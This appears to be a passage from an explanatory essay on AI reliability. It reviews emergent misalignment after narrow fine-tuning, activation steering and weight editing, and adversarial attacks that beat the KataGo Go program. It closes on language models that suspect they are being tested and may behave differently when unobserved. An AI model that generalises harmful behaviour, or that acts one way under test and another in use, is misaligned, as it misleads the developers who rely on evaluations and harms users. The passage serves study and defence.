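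The result for Qwen3.8-27B is encouraging, but the training may simply have changed this model less, because the LoRA adapters used for fine-tuning reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, and some of its bad answers may reflect this loss.

Domingues and colleagues also found that the usual eight questions miss a lot. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave almost no misaligned answers to these questions on average, yet Δ for discrimination was 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the eight questions, Δ typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance. A developer who tested only with those questions could miss a change or misjudge its nature.

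### Rival explanations of emergent misalignment

One explanation is that a language model learns from its pretraining data to imitate many kinds of speaker. Bad advice is evidence of a reckless or malicious speaker, so training on it strengthens that character in every subject. Nadaf tested this by having Qwen2.5-14B process the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal values therefore came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences were largely in the same directions.

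He then removed these directions from the internal values throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are strong evidence that the directions can cause misalignment. They are weaker evidence about why narrow training has broad effects, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Misaligned answers may have fallen because the model had not learned that behaviour, rather than because the behaviour was kept from generalising.

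Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the effect by how similar a prompt is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal values for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no consistent relation when they instead told the original models to act evil. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model an evil character that appears whatever the prompt.

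Format also mattered in their experiments. The same content caused a little under half as much misalignment when they wrote it as code instead of as advice. They suggest this is because advice is closer to the test questions, which are mostly requests for advice or opinions.

Forgetting may also play a part, since narrow training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They looked for a learning-rate schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less broad harm, but none they tried made a meaningful difference. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became. They could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores across test questions from the model's internal values before fine-tuning.

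The accounts of Nadaf and of Li and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. The published misaligned models that Nadaf compared had all been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Li and colleagues also found that models trained on such advice share a direction, but that the direction in models trained on insecure code is nearly unrelated to it. A model could learn a general representation of a reckless speaker and still apply it most strongly to prompts that resemble its training data.

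The evidence for Pope and Belrose's argument is mixed. Training on a narrow task carried over to new situations, as their argument requires, and training on good examples might carry over just as widely. But the loss measured only how well the model reproduced insecure code or bad advice, not the behavior that carried over. Li and colleagues' distances could help developers, who can calculate them before fine-tuning and concentrate their tests on the prompts most likely to be affected.

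### Steering and editing

Developers can also try to change a model's internal values or weights directly, without further training. Steering adds a vector to the internal values while the model is running,

h′ = h + αv,

where h stands for the original values, v for a direction associated with, say, honesty, and α for the strength. To remove a direction of length 1 instead, they calculate

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

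If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This removes everything the model represented along v, including anything useful.

Steering is quick and reversible, and it can have large effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after training on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time and scored 46.2% on an honesty test, down from 56.3%. Two versions of steering towards honesty raised that score to 79.4% and 74.6%, but they reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

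Using a vector taken from a different model can also do harm. When Li and colleagues removed a model's own misalignment direction, misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in another copy of the same base model, one trained on insecure code, misaligned answers rose to 15.28%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), as its title indicates, concerns cases where steering itself causes broad misalignment.

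Editing changes the weights, so the result is permanent and needs no extra computation when the model runs. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of finished models, but none removed it. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the internal pattern behind the misalignment re-formed in the directions he had cleared. Steering and editing are useful for testing an explanation or suppressing a known fault, but developers still need behavioural tests to find out whether the fault is gone and what else has changed.

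### When a good record can replace understanding

If neither training nor direct intervention guarantees good behaviour, a developer can still cite a model's past performance as evidence. People accept this kind of evidence for medicines. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for many decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London argues that careful tests of accuracy and reliability can also justify using an opaque system. Explanations are not always a better guide than such tests, since many treatments that didn't work were backed by convincing theories.

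Testing a model repeatedly without a failure can show how high its failure rate is likely to be at most. If a model has a failure rate of p, the probability of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times daily, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

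The calculation assumes that the tested cases are a fair sample of the cases that will arise in use, and that the model stays the same, including how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Medicines often satisfy these assumptions well enough, because a pill cannot detect that it is in a trial and one patient's body is broadly similar to another's. Antibiotics are a partial exception because bacteria evolve resistance. An antibiotic with an excellent record can therefore stop working even though the drug has not changed. A comparable problem arises for an AI model if people search for its weaknesses.

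### An amateur's wins against a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that learned by methods similar to AlphaZero's and is stronger than any human in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

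The attacker won by exploiting a flaw in KataGo's play rather than by playing Go well. Its most successful strategy led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the attacker then slowly surrounded. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs.

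KataGo trained on millions of games against itself, but these games contained little information about such rings because strong players seldom create them. Its record was a good guide to how it would do against normal opponents, but a poor one to how it would do against someone looking for a weakness.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the improved program along with two other defences. One defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them, and the other used a different architecture. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still defeat every version.

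This is discouraging for Pope and Belrose's approach, because Go should be an easy case. The rules are exact, the reward always matches who won, and developers can generate as many training games as their computing budget allows. Gradient descent corrected the faults that training exposed but left others. Still, an attacker who needs many games against a fixed copy of the model has a harder task if the developer limits access and keeps updating it.

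### Consistency over repeated tries

The way people calculate a score can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try and its mistakes are random, it will get a question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). The second figure matters more to a developer who needs the right answer every time.

A developer can deal with random mistakes fairly easily by running the model several times and taking the most common answer. This doesn't help if the model always fails on the same 3% of questions, for example because they involve reading a chart. A developer whose application relies on charts would then get much worse results than they would expect from the overall score.

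A 97% success rate may be good enough for a single question to a chatbot. An agent that must complete 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of success and no way to correct mistakes, would finish only about 22% of its tasks.

### Models that consider they are being tested

In drug trials, researchers often keep patients from knowing whether they received the drug or a placebo, because knowing can affect the results. Language models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that if a model is capable enough and has goals of its own, developers will not be able to convince it that a simulated environment is the real world.

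Suppose a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests but considers in 95% of them that it may be under test. Only the other 150 tests show how it behaves without that suspicion. If the suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, the earlier limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still applies. If it does, the developer can rely only on those 150 tests, and the limit rises twentyfold to 3/150, or 2%.

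A model that considers whether it is being tested may behave differently as a result, though not necessarily better. Developers can make tests more realistic or compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test, but a more capable model may detect subtler signs. They can also monitor the model while customers use it, which avoids the artificial setting but may reveal a failure only after it has done harm.
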